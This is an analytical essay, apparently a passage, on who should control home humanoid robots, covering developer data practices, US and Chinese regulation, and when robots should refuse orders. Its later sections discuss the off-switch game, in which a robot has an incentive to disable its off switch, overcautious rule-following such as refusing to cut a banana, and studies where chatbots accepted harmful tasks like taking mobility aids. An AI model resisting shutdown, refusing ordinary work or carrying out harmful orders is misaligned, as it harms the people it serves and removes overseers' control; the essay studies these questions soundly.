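A developer and its customers both want a robot that doesn't hurt people, and much of the case for developer control rests on this shared interest. But the company can also use its control for purposes its customers don't share. It gains from long recordings, from customers who keep paying, and from having few complaints to answer. It may also be too careful. Someone whose hands shake too much to lift a kettle may want help with hot water more than with anything else, and would accept a small risk of a spill to make tea without waiting for a carer. The company may still not allow it, because it faces a lawsuit if NEO spills the water but no penalty if the customer goes without tea.

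Developers can answer that they will loosen such limits as the robot improves, and that a company with a reputation to protect has good reason to treat its customers well. Børnich describes privacy as a sliding scale, with owners choosing how much to permit. But according to Road to VR, he also says that NEO works better the more data its owner gives up. The developer decides how much worse the robot works for owners who give less, so it can make privacy easier or harder to choose without removing the choice.

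### People who never agreed

If dinner guests arrive while the expert is still laying the table, they may be recorded, even though only the owner booked the session and let the expert in. Kathleen McGee, a lawyer who formerly led the internet and technology bureau of the New York Attorney General's office, told TechRadar that a company like 1X collects images of everyone in the household, including children. One person's consent can't cover all of these people, however carefully the developer words the question.

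AgiBot, a Chinese humanoid maker, makes its customers responsible for obtaining other people's consent. Its *LinkSoul Platform Privacy Policy* requires people who import pictures, video or sound to customise their robot to first obtain explicit consent from anyone with rights in the material, and makes them legally liable if they don't. AgiBot accepts no duty to check, though it may delete the material and suspend the service if somebody complains. This works for a photograph that a user chooses to upload. If a developer applied the same rule to everything a home robot sees, the owner would have to obtain consent from visitors such as plumbers. Boston Dynamics' *Privacy Policy* similarly states that the company collects information from the robots it sells or leases "with your consent". In a warehouse, that consent usually comes from the employer of the people the robot walks past.

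According to BGR, supporters of remote help reply that households already give up privacy whenever they let in a cleaner or an electrician. The comparison is fair for the session itself, and a blurred picture may well reveal less than a cleaner sees. But guests can see an electrician and avoid private topics, while they may not realise that someone is watching through the cameras of the robot carrying the plates. A recording can also reach people whom nobody in the house has met, which an electrician's vague memory of the house is unlikely to do.

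Private images recorded by a less capable home robot have already leaked. In 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 vacuum cleaner took photographs in testers' homes to train its AI. Contract workers in Venezuela labelled the objects in them, and some of the pictures ended up in closed groups on social media, including one of a woman on the toilet. SMARTmania notes that the testers had agreed to the data collection, and that both iRobot and the company that organised the labelling called the sharing a breach of contract. The contracts did not keep the photographs private. 1X can say that the experts who steer its robot are its own employees, which is an improvement, but it would have to take the same care over everyone who later watches or labels the recordings.

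### What deletion leaves behind

If a guest objects the next morning and 1X deletes the recording of the dinner, the recording will still influence any model the company has already trained on it. Training adjusts a very large number of values inside the model, a little for each example, and every recording affects many of the same values, so there is no separate part that an engineer could remove. The sure way to undo the recording's influence is to retrain the model without it, and few companies would do that for one guest. McGee calls a model trained on sensitive data "virtually impossible to completely unwind".

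Developers reasonably answer that a model retains skills but not the scenes in which it learned them. A robot that has learned from thousands of kitchens should be able to hold a mug without retaining any information about whose mugs it learned from. This is probably true of most of what a robot learns. It is less reassuring for a model that generates video, such as the 1X World Model, which could in principle reproduce something close to a scene from its training. Either way, opting out before the first session protects a household far better than opting out afterwards, and guests can rarely opt out at all.

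Others may also be able to obtain the recordings that the developer keeps. McGee warns of subpoenas, search warrants and intruders. 1X's privacy policy allows it to give personal information to the authorities when it believes in good faith that this is necessary or appropriate to comply with the law. The police would not need to search a home remotely through NEO if the pictures they wanted were already on a server. TechRadar considers such a remote search by anyone very unlikely.

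### Limits that can disappear

The developer's ability to block dangerous uses protects guests and neighbours only while the developer chooses to use it. A drone maker that programs its aircraft not to take off near airports can remove that restriction in the next update. 1X has blocked NEO from cooking because it thinks the robot isn't ready. If a rival's robot starts cooking and customers begin to cancel their NEO orders, 1X will have to decide again with its income at stake, and its terms don't require it to consult people who might be near the robot. People who never signed a contract with the developer can rely on such a limit only if somebody else has the power to keep it in place.

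## The case for control by public authorities

A robot's buyer and seller can agree on a price that suits them both while people who had no say in the sale bear part of the risk. The robot may film a cleaner, knock over a visiting child or pass malware to a neighbour's robot. Supporters of public control conclude that the state should decide who may hold each of the six powers, much as it decides who may drive and what brakes a car must have.

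Supporters of public control also argue that buyers' choices can put the whole country at risk. A household loses little if a foreign intelligence service obtains a map of its rooms, so it has little reason to pay more for a robot that keeps the map private. But maps of a million homes, including those of soldiers and officials, could be very valuable to that service. Similarly, warehouse operators save money by buying imported robots, but none of them accounts for the risk that the economy will come to depend on one foreign supplier.

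The state could control humanoid robots without operating them. It could require a warning light that nobody can disable, or forbid developers to remove a safety limit without permission, and leave owners and developers to run the robots within those rules. It could also keep some robots off the market. Or it could reserve the power to stop every robot of a given type, which would be useful after a fatal accident but dangerous if a government wanted to intimidate people. In 2026 the United States used its control over what companies may sell, while China began to write rules for the robots themselves.

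### How the United States closed its market to new foreign robots

On 27 July 2026, a group of security agencies convened by the White House sent the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) a national security determination that advanced robots produced abroad posed an unacceptable risk. The next day the FCC, which regulates radio and telecoms equipment, added these robots to its Covered List of dangerous equipment. The FCC's public notice (2026) gives two reasons. Dependence on foreign suppliers could disrupt the economy, and hostile parties could use the robots' network connections to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots".

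The FCC, the US telecoms regulator, can keep robots out of the country because most electronic devices need its authorisation before anyone may import, advertise or sell them, and it cannot authorise equipment on its Covered List. The law lets the FCC change the list only at the direction of national security authorities and obliges it to act on their determinations (FCC, 2026), so it did not assess the danger itself. Those authorities relied partly on a flaw found in early 2026 that gave outsiders access to cameras, microphones and maps in homes around the world (Deseret News, 2026).

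The list covers far more than humanoids. According to *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, by the law firm Sidley, a covered robot moves over the ground, works at a distance from its operator and weighs more than 4.4 pounds (two kilograms), including any dock. It also has a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits a second, and control software. The software can run on the robot or elsewhere, and the definition expressly includes AI models. Robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers count if they meet these conditions, according to *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates. The definition excludes connected cars, drones, medical devices and stationary industrial robots.

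A robot counts as "foreign-produced" unless it passes the test for a "domestic end product" under the Buy American Act, which governs federal purchasing. To pass, the robot must be manufactured in the United States, and American components must make up more than 65% of the total component cost. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. (K&L Gates gives 70%, but Sidley takes its figure from the procurement regulation itself.) If a company in Ohio assembles a robot from $10,000 of parts, the robot is foreign if $6,000 of those parts are American and domestic if $7,000 are, though a new model with the same $7,000 share would fail in 2029. A Japanese gearbox counts against the robot as much as a Chinese one. It doesn't matter where engineers designed the robot or wrote its software.

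A manufacturer whose robot fails the domestic-content test can apply for conditional approval from the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense. Applicants must disclose their owners, their parts and suppliers, and where the design and onboard software come from. They must also say how many people they will hire in the United States, how much factory space they will add and how much they will invest, and report their progress every quarter. The department can withdraw its approval and bar the company from applying again, and its decisions are final. Applications close on 1 January 2028. After that, a foreign manufacturer without approval must meet the test.

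The listing doesn't affect robots that people already own. Shops may keep importing and selling any model that the FCC authorised before 28 July, and federal agencies may buy any robot. Customers can therefore still buy an older foreign model, with any security flaws it has, while a safer successor from the same manufacturer needs approval before it can be sold. The listing mainly limits future dependence on foreign robots and does much less to reduce the risk from models already on sale.

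### Why listed robots needed a waiver to receive updates

The FCC's rules would have made it illegal to fix the software of these older models. Manufacturers can normally make small changes to an authorised device, including security updates, without applying for a new authorisation. But in October 2025 the FCC adopted a rule that barred everything on the Covered List from this procedure. Once the FCC added foreign robots to the list, the rule would have stopped companies from lawfully correcting even a dangerous flaw in a robot sold years earlier.

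The FCC's engineering office suspended the rule for these robots on the day of the listing. Until at least 1 January 2029, the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows software updates that reduce harm to consumers, including security patches and changes that keep a robot compatible with other systems. The waiver applies only to previously authorised models and does not cover hardware changes. Foreign drones had no similar waiver for a month after the FCC listed them in December 2025.

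The waiver is sensible, but it conflicts with part of the argument for the listing. The security agencies warned that someone could take over foreign robots through their network connections. Yet the waiver lets foreign manufacturers keep changing the robots' software over those connections, because known flaws would otherwise go unrepaired. The condition that updates reduce harm may not restrict manufacturers much, since one update can repair a flaw and also change how the robot behaves.

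The waiver's end date also matters to owners, because someone who buys an older foreign model in late 2028 can count on only a few weeks of lawful updates. The FCC may extend the waiver, as it already has for drones. By setting a date, the FCC has taken some control over changes to the software, because it can forbid updates even though it can't write them.

### What Congress has still to decide

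Some members of Congress had proposed reaching a similar result through security reviews. U.S. Congress' *GUARD Act of 2026* (2026), short for Guarding the U.S. against Adversarial Robotics Dominance, would have security agencies review humanoid and four-legged robots from China and other adversary countries. Those that posed an unacceptable risk would go on the Covered List. The FCC's listing has since superseded much of this proposal because it covers more kinds of robots, from every foreign country.

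Part of the GUARD Act survives in the annual defence bill, which the House of Representatives passed on 22 July, but accounts of that part differ. Chen, in *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*, reports that Section 163 would stop the Pentagon from buying, leasing or operating humanoids linked to foreign adversaries, but would not restrict commercial sales. The House Select Committee on China's *Effort to Ban Chinese Robots Moves Forward in House-Passed NDAA* (2026) describes a requirement for the Pentagon to begin determining whether Chinese robots should be banned nationwide. The section's heading, as listed by the legislative tracker BillSponsor, mentions only procurement and use, which supports Chen's account of Section 163. A ban on military use would add to the FCC's listing, which does not cover the government's own purchases.

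The provision was not yet law in early December 2026. *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (Huber, 2026) notes that House and Senate negotiators were still working on a final text at the end of November. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the bill together with defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*, but lawmakers had not agreed on the spending total either. The midterm elections made the outcome harder to predict. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, and if the bill fails before then, lawmakers will have to start again.

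### China's licences, identity codes and ethics standard

China makes most of the world's humanoids, so its government can also restrict who receives them. From 29 December 2026, exporters will need a licence to send certain legged robots abroad, along with specified joints, software and technologies. The commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times, says armies could use these items for reconnaissance and bomb disposal. Owners abroad may then depend on Chinese officials for spare parts. If the officials apply the software controls to updates, an American with an older Chinese robot could need a Chinese licence for the same fix that the FCC's waiver allows.

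Chinese authorities are building a system to identify every humanoid robot. In June 2026, a standards committee under the industry ministry launched a platform in Beijing to track each robot from development and sale to repair and recycling. Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) describes a planned 29-character identity code: two characters for the country, four for the company, six for the model and seventeen for the individual robot. Identity cards for robots are supposed to follow. A draft guideline from August, reported in RTHK's *China moots at least 100 standards for humanoid robots* (2026), includes identifiers in a plan for at least 100 key standards by 2028.

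These codes could work like car number plates. Investigators could identify a robot that had injured someone even if its owner had disappeared, and a manufacturer could warn the current owner of a second-hand robot about a fault, provided someone had recorded the sale. That would remove one reason for a developer to forbid resale, as 1X's early terms appear to do. The code contains nothing about the owner, but a platform that tracks sales and repairs could presumably link the two, giving officials a list of who has a robot at home. The code would not give anyone a way to stop the robot.

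The proposed ethics standard deals more directly with the robot's behaviour. The industry ministry published it on 2 December 2026 for comment until 9 December, and it is not yet in force. According to Global Times, every robot would need a unique, tamper-proof identifier. Companies would have to encrypt biometric data, such as descriptions of faces, and delete data within set time limits. All data on a robot would also have to be deleted when it was scrapped. Eastern Eye adds that companies could not put basic companionship behind a paywall, so developers could not charge lonely people extra for conversations they had come to rely on.

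The proposal would also let users turn off a robot's emotional mode with one touch. This mode covers features such as affectionate conversation. The robot could still walk, lift and record with it off, so some reports are wrong to call this a general off switch. The robot would also have to make clear that it is a robot, though reports differ on how often. Global Times describes a continuous duty while the robot is on, whereas Eastern Eye describes a notice each time it starts, followed by occasional reminders.

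These rules would protect residents against companies much better than a privacy policy that the developer can rewrite. They offer less protection against the state, because the reported provisions limit what companies may keep but not what the authorities may ask them to hand over.

### Does it matter where a robot comes from?

Critics of rules based on origin argue that a domestic robot can be just as intrusive as a foreign one. The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure's *The Robot Is Not the Problem*, an essay written before the FCC listed robots, criticises a Senate bill that would stop federal agencies from using ground robots made by companies under Chinese, Russian, North Korean or Iranian control. It mainly argues that a robot must perceive its surroundings to work, and therefore records them wherever its manufacturer is based. A robot that inspects equipment at a power station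 also records the building, the staff and their routines. The manufacturer can train new models on these recordings and combine them with recordings from all its other customers.

According to the essay, such records could harm the country, the customer and passers-by. An enemy could learn the layout of the country's infrastructure, a competitor could learn the customer's trade secrets, and passers-by could lose control over pictures of their faces and movements. Only the first of these harms requires a foreign government to be involved. The essay cites General Motors, an American company, which passed records of people's driving to data brokers, who sold them to insurers. Many drivers found out when their premiums rose.

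This objection also applies to the FCC's listing. A robot designed by a foreign company but built in the United States may escape the ban, as the law firm Fenwick points out. It could run a Chinese AI model and send its recordings to China, and still pass if enough of its parts were American. NEO would also pass on those terms, since 1X builds it in California, and nobody would check who can steer it remotely or change the program that controls its warning lights. The FCC counts AI models as part of a robot but does not consider them when deciding whether the robot is foreign.

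Supporters of rules on origin have a good argument that two robots with identical software could pose different risks to a country, because different governments could give orders to the companies behind them. Michael Robbins, who heads a trade association for makers of uncrewed vehicles, told Congress that Chinese companies are subject to laws that compel cooperation with state intelligence. In his written testimony, Robbins (2026) also stresses that connected robots can move and act as well as record. American courts can punish an American developer that misuses its access, but they have much less power over a company whose staff and servers are in Hangzhou.

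This is more reassuring for the country than for its residents, because a rule about which government can see inside a bedroom does little for a person who doesn't want any government to see it. The essay notes that American authorities, too, can obtain data from American companies, in some cases without a judge's approval.

Robbins also argues that restrictions become more expensive as people buy more robots. By the time the United States restricted Chinese drones, one manufacturer accounted for 96% of the drones detected in American airspace. The rising expense is a strong reason to act before foreign robots are common, but it supports setting design rules early just as much.

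A robot's origin is also easier to check than its behaviour. An inspector can visit a factory and check a list of parts, but an AI model may behave differently in a home than in a laboratory, and an update can change whatever the inspector tested. A government that can't reliably verify what a robot will do has some reason to care who can change it. This argument gives little support to the FCC's test, however, because a company that meets the domestic-content requirement can be based anywhere and still hold the signing key.

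The exact form of the listing makes more sense as industrial policy. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports it, considers it mainly a security measure but acknowledges that it also protects American manufacturers from foreign competition. The FCC's *What They Are Saying* (2026) quotes two American robot makers, Boston Dynamics and Standard Bots, among the supporters. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* that the measure is widely seen as aimed at China. Yet it shuts out new German and Japanese robots, which are not subject to Chinese intelligence law, while a robot of Chinese design can qualify if it is built in America. Both results fit an effort to bring factories and suppliers to the United States. The US government could have written a narrower rule, as it did for connected cars, where it restricts only links with China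 or Russia.

Countries still have a security reason to want domestic suppliers. China's new export licences show that a government can restrict the supply of robot joints, and a country that makes none would have few alternatives. But this risk matters more to factories and armies than to people worried about cameras in their homes.

The listing could also weaken owners' control. One of the manufacturers most affected is Unitree, whose customers can install their own AI models. An American team that wanted to repeat the Delhi group's experiment with a new model of Unitree robot would now need an exemption. According to K&L Gates, the FCC has also proposed cutting the number of foreign robots that a company can import for research from 4,000 to 40.

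The essay's solution is for customers to negotiate contracts that give them ownership of everything the robot records at their site, require the manufacturer to get permission before training on it, and specify where the data goes. A port or an oil refinery has the lawyers to insist on these terms, but a family buying one robot does not, and its guests are not parties to the contract. The market has not solved the problem either, since according to the essay no major manufacturer processes data only on the robot by default. If the objection is right, it supports public rules on design that would apply to domestic and foreign robots alike, as the European Union's product law largely does.

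Such rules would do more for residents and passers-by than rules on origin, because they limit what anyone with access to the robot can do with it, including its owner. China's proposed ethics standard, for example, would prohibit robots from starting intimate physical contact without explicit consent. If that consent has to come from the person the robot would touch, the robot would sometimes have to disobey its owner.

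## The case for robots that can refuse orders

A robot that needs consent before touching somebody will sometimes have to disobey its owner. Some people go further and argue that a humanoid robot shouldn't completely obey any owner, developer or government, because all of them can give orders that are harmful, mistaken or in conflict with somebody else's.

Obeying an order can harm someone, and two people's orders can conflict. A man might tell a household robot to stand in the bedroom doorway so that his partner can't leave. A woman might tell it to give her father his evening tablets, not knowing that her brother already did so an hour ago. If one flatmate wants the back door open and another wants it locked, the robot can't obey both, so it needs a rule about whose order takes priority, and any such rule will require it to refuse one of them.

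The idea that robots should refuse some orders dates back at least to Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from a 1942 short story, which tell a robot to obey people unless this would harm a human being. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, recall that in 2009 roboticists said they couldn't build these laws into a machine because the laws were in English. Language models have removed that obstacle, since a developer can now write rules in ordinary English and place them in front of every request the model receives.

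### Robots as tools

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson opposes treating a robot as something that could have a conscience. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she argued that people own robots and determine their goals, directly or through how the robots learn, so no robot should carry legal or moral responsibility for what it does. By "slaves" she meant servants that people own. She worried that people who treat machines as persons will treat real people worse and lose track of who is responsible.

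On this view, if NEO won't carry a hot pan, it is 1X rather than the robot that has refused. The distinction matters most after an accident, when a company might want to say that the robot made its own decision.

But tools already have limits. A microwave oven stops when somebody opens the door, and it is still a tool. Bryson's argument counts against holding robots responsible for their own conduct, but it allows robots to decline some orders because an identifiable person designed them to. The harder disagreement is about limits that require judgement. The oven's door switch does the same thing every time, and an engineer can explain why. A model that must decide whether "put Grandma's walking frame in the hall" is tidying or cruelty applies a distinction that nobody has fully written down.

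Anyone who wants people to be responsible for what robots do therefore has reason to keep such judgements few and simple, but a household robot can't avoid them altogether. Barez (2026) points out in *AI robots can go rogue* that pouring boiling water takes the same movement whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A limit on movement that prevented the second would also prevent the first. If the robot can't judge the situation, its developer must either keep it away from kettles or let it pour wherever somebody points.

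### Refusing a task and resisting a stop

A robot that wrongly refuses to move a box does nothing, and its owner can usually move the box herself. But if the robot wrongly carries on when she tries to stop it, she may have no way to prevent the harm. People who favour refusal can therefore limit people's power to give a robot tasks without limiting their power to stop it.

Asimov's laws forbid a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm, and they rank both duties above obedience. A robot that followed them strictly would have to refuse an order to hurt someone, but it would also have to ignore an order to stop if its program calculated that its work was keeping somebody safe.

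A robot that refuses to fetch an inhaler may do serious harm by doing nothing. If a robot is halfway through lifting a man out of bed when his daughter shouts "stop", it should lower him and then do nothing more, rather than freeze or let go. Lowering him is a safe stop, not resistance to the order. A robot should also treat "let go of me" as an order to stop, whoever says it, even though it sounds like a new task.

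### The off-switch game

A robot could resist being switched off even without a survival instinct. If it is programmed to deliver as many coffees as possible, it has an incentive to disable its off switch, because it cannot deliver coffee while it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed removing this incentive by making the robot uncertain about what the person wants and letting it learn from the person's decision to press the switch.

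In their game, the robot is considering an action worth an amount U to a person. U may be positive or negative, and the robot has only a range of estimates for it. The robot can act without asking, which on average is worth E[U], the expected value of U. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the person always judges correctly. She allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, which replaces every negative value with zero. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than either U or 0, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better whenever the robot's estimates include both good and bad results.

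For example, a robot tidying a study could throw away a pile of old papers. Doing so is worth +10 if the papers are rubbish (a 60% chance) and −10 if the owner needs them (a 40% chance).

| What the robot does | If the papers are rubbish (60%) | If the owner needs them (40%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws them away without asking | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
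| Asks an owner who never errs | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Asks an owner who errs a quarter of the time | +7.5 | −2.5 | 3.5 |

If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 10e. This is less than 2, the value of acting without asking, only when e exceeds 0.4. Acting without asking goes wrong 40% of the time, so asking helps as long as the owner errs less often than that.

A more confident robot has less reason to ask. If it is 95% sure that the papers are rubbish, it does better to act than to ask if the owner errs more than 5% of the time. This would be reasonable if the 95% were accurate, but a robot that overestimates its own judgement would ignore people who know better. Larger possible losses give the robot more reason to ask. If the loss from throwing away the wrong papers were 100 instead of 10, a robot that is 95% sure should still ask unless the owner errs more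 than about a third of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people should not control a robot's off switch. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it is clear what the car should do and the passenger has little idea. They also found that a robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants asks too often to be useful. The loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, and there are many in a kitchen.

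The result depends on the strong assumptions that the robot aims at what is good for the person, that there is only one person and one decision, and that the person's choice is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might have reason to disable its switch, find out more, and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) objects that the original calculations for people who make mistakes rest on unrealistic assumptions about the robot's estimates and the pattern of human error. A robot that learned its chores by imitation may not calculate expected values at all. These limits make the game more useful as advice to designers than as a prediction about the robots now on sale.

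It also doesn't settle whose payoff counts. The paper discusses a designer who builds the robot for a customer, but this designer only chooses how uncertain the robot should be about what the customer wants. The paper leaves adding a second human to later research. Suppose making tea is worth +10 to an owner with shaking hands and −10 to a developer that fears a lawsuit. A robot built to serve the owner makes the tea and one built to serve the developer doesn't, and both have played the game perfectly. When owner and developer disagree, somebody has to decide whose value to use for U before anyone can calculate what the robot should do.

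### When the order is a mistake

The woman with the tablets wants her father to be well, but her order would defeat that purpose. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person whose orders don't always match what she wants. The robot uses a series of her orders to estimate what she cares about, then does whatever best fits that estimate, even if she has just ordered something else.

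They proved that if the robot's model of people is correct, the best robot of this kind does at least as well as one that always obeys, and does better if the person ever makes mistakes. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by departing from her orders, but the longer it needs to learn what she wants, because her orders are poorer evidence of it.

But a robot's model of what people want will often be wrong. For example, a robot's program might account for speed and cleanliness but have no way to represent quiet. When the baby has just fallen asleep, the owner tells the robot to put the vacuum cleaner away and use a broom. The broom is slower and leaves more dust, so a preference for speed or cleanliness can't explain the order. The program treats the order as an error, and the robot keeps vacuuming.

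Simulations by Milli and colleagues produced the same kind of failure. Robots that overlooked some of the features people cared about disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots that considered irrelevant features as well as the right ones obeyed more, and still eventually did better than robots that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest a trial period, ten orders long in their simulation, during which the robot obeys every order while checking whether it can make sense of them. If it often can't, it should keep obeying after the trial, because its picture of the person is probably wrong.

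They advise that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers should err on the side of obedience for now. That seems right for mistaken orders, especially since a home robot can question an order instead of overruling it. For example, it can say that the father had his tablets at six and ask whether he should have more.

The same advice does not protect the woman behind the bedroom door. In the model, the person and the robot have the same goal, and her partner is not mistaken about what he wants. A robot that understood him perfectly would block the doorway, and asking him to confirm the order would not help her. Any reason to refuse him must come from outside his preferences, either from what she wants or from a rule that protects her.

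### Control without complete obedience

A robot that can refuse an order and can't be overridden is not under complete human control in the sense used so far. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposes a different standard, which grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons and doesn't require anyone to be able to command the machine at every moment.

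Their account has two conditions. The tracking condition requires the machine's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires the machine's actions to be traceable to at least one person in its design or operation who understands what it can do and recognises their own responsibility for it.

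The robot that blocks the bedroom door on command shows how human control differs from obedience. Its owner may hold all six powers, but the robot ignores the most important consideration, which is that a person wants to leave. If it stepped aside, it would disobey its owner but respond to that person's wish. So a refusal can be a sign of human control, provided that somebody chose the limit on the robot's obedience and can answer for it.

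Tracing is harder for a learned model. The developer's engineers may understand how they trained it but know nothing about the household, while the owner knows the household but has no practical way to check the model. Barez asks whether the blame for an injury should fall on the person who gave the command, the company that built the body or the firm that trained the model, and notes that courts haven't yet tested the laws that seem to apply. If all three can reasonably say they didn't understand what the robot would do, the tracing condition fails.

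The "relevant" reasons in the tracking condition could include those of a visitor or a neighbour. The account doesn't rank these reasons when they conflict, so somebody still has to decide that the partner's wish to leave outweighs the owner's order.

### Can the models recognise a harmful order?

ASIMOV, a series of tests from Google DeepMind, measures whether AI models can recognise undesirable instructions. Sermanet and colleagues built the first version from photographs of homes and offices and from hospital reports of injuries. They used AI models to add hazards to the photographs and to write instructions, some harmful and some not. They asked a model whether each instruction was undesirable and compared its answers with human judgements. In one example, a recycling robot gets an order to ignore a curious child beside it and crush the rubbish.

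Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the right answer 83.6% of the time without any written rules, compared with about half the time for random guessing. It scored 85.1% when given Asimov's Three Laws before each question, and 88.8% with the best set of rules in the published comparison. Even these small gains may overstate the benefit of the rules, because the researchers asked a vaguer question when they gave the model none.

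Rules can also make a model too cautious. In a live demonstration, one model objected to cutting a banana because one of its rules protected fragile items. A household would soon tire of such a robot, and the owner would probably switch the rules off if they could.

The second version, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), tested stronger models on 319 scenarios based on real injuries, such as a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury 92.3% of the time on average, but the top models were only 74% accurate at judging whether a proposed action would make things safer or more dangerous. A robot deciding whether to carry out an order needs this second ability more, because it must predict what its own action will do.

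The models also often failed to apply a particular robot's physical limits. The researchers used 164 images in which at least one object broke a stated limit, such as a maximum weight of 20 kilograms, and asked the models to point to the objects the robot could handle. Depending on the model, between 38.6% and 75% of the answers broke the limit. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 scored 27% and 40% lower at recognising risks in short videos of accidents than in written scenarios.

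Smaller models, the kind that can run quickly on a robot, generally did worse. Owners who want to keep everything on board for privacy may therefore get a robot with poorer judgement about danger. This disadvantage may not last, since Jindal and colleagues found that extra time to reason helped small models too, and that training on worked examples of safety reasoning produced models that beat all the larger ones at respecting physical limits.

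These two tests measure whether a model recognises danger, but a robot could recognise a harmful order and still carry it out. Google's developers use other safeguards too. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), their report on an earlier robot model, describes several layers of protection, including separate low-level systems to avoid collisions. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, a newer test called ASIMOV-Agentic accompanied the release of Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026. *ARC* considers such tests necessary but insufficient, because they check a model under test conditions and don't establish what a particular robot may do in a particular place.

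Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, came closer to testing refusal. They told four chatbots, in the versions available in December 2023, to respond as the controller of a robot with arms, and asked whether each task on a list was acceptable and how difficult it would be. The list mixed ordinary chores with 31 harmful tasks, including theft, blackmail and domestic abuse.

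| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable, out of 31 |
|---|---|
| HuggingChat (running Llama 2) | 10 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 |
| Gemini | 3 |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 |

All four accepted an order to take away somebody's mobility aid without permission. This would leave a wheelchair user unable to leave, which is similar to blocking the doorway. The harm is easy to miss because the task looks like moving furniture.

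The study is useful as a warning but can't show how today's robots behave. The researchers ran each question once and had no robot act on the answers, and developers have since replaced all four models. The standard was also severe, since a single failure made a model unsafe. The wide gap between the best and worst models suggests that developers can do a great deal about harmful orders. Asking whether a task was acceptable also reduced wrong answers of all kinds from about a fifth of the total to about an eighth.

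Azeem and colleagues counted it as safe when a chatbot refused an ordinary task. That is fair for an experiment, but a refusal may not be safe for someone who depends on a robot to bring food or medicine. The two chatbots that accepted the most harmful tasks never refused a harmless one, which suggests that caution about harm may make a chatbot somewhat less useful.

A robot that can refuse may also refuse some people more than others. In a separate experiment, the researchers put descriptions of people into robot tasks and measured how two language models completed them. GPT-3.5 gave low trust to blind, mute and paralysed people as partners in a shared task. Mistral 7B rated Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people as high security risks. When the task was to help hotel guests with their luggage, GPT-3.5 favoured a white guest over an African American one, but a Black guest over a white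 one. The tracking condition requires a robot to respond to reasons, and a model that changes its choice when "African American" is replaced with "Black" isn't doing that. If a robot used similar associations to decide whose orders to trust, it could obey a disabled resident's carer more readily than the resident.

More recent findings are similarly mixed. Barez reports that AI-driven robots readily rejected an order to hit somebody, but that researchers could still get them to do dangerous things. He concludes that robots need physical protections that work even when the model is wrong. Refusal is still worth having because it can stop careless orders and some malicious ones, but a resident shouldn't have to rely on it.

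### Who decides what a robot refuses

Someone has to decide which orders a robot refuses, and whoever does will have a good deal of control over it, even if the aim is for no one to have complete control. If 1X sets the rules for its NEO robot, the developer has that control. If a ministry sets them, the government has it, and the ministry could add a rule to refuse help to people it dislikes. If owners set their own rules, they can delete any that get in their way.

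The evidence supports letting robots refuse only a short list of orders. Orders to strike, restrain or trap a person are dangerous enough to justify some mistaken refusals, and a fixed rule against them is easier to explain and to trace to its author than a general instruction to be good. For most other orders, the advice to err on the side of obedience seems sound, provided the robot asks first when a mistake would be serious.

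In the off-switch game, the person who answers the robot is also the person who gains or loses. In a home these are often different people, and the robot should then ask the one whom the action affects. Azeem and colleagues apply this to mobility aids, which they think a robot should move only with the user's permission or when that permission is certain. Under the same rule, a patient could agree to have her leg held during physiotherapy, but her son could not agree for her. The rule works less well for a toddler, or for someone with dementia who refuses medicine they need. In those cases, a person responsible for their care has to decide.

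Refusing an order is also different from reporting it, and a robot can refuse to block a door without being told to report anyone. One set of rules that Sermanet and colleagues generated, for research and not for use in real robots, tells the robot to report safety hazards and security breaches to the appropriate authorities. That could be sensible in a factory, but in a home it would give a machine with cameras a standing reason to inform on the people who live there.

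A robot's ability to refuse orders offers the least protection against whoever can change its software. A developer that can install updates without the owner's agreement can remove the robot's refusal to follow an order and then give that order.

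## Does remote access by the developer make robots safer?

Remote access makes robots safer only if the repairs it delivers prevent more harm than the break-ins it makes possible.

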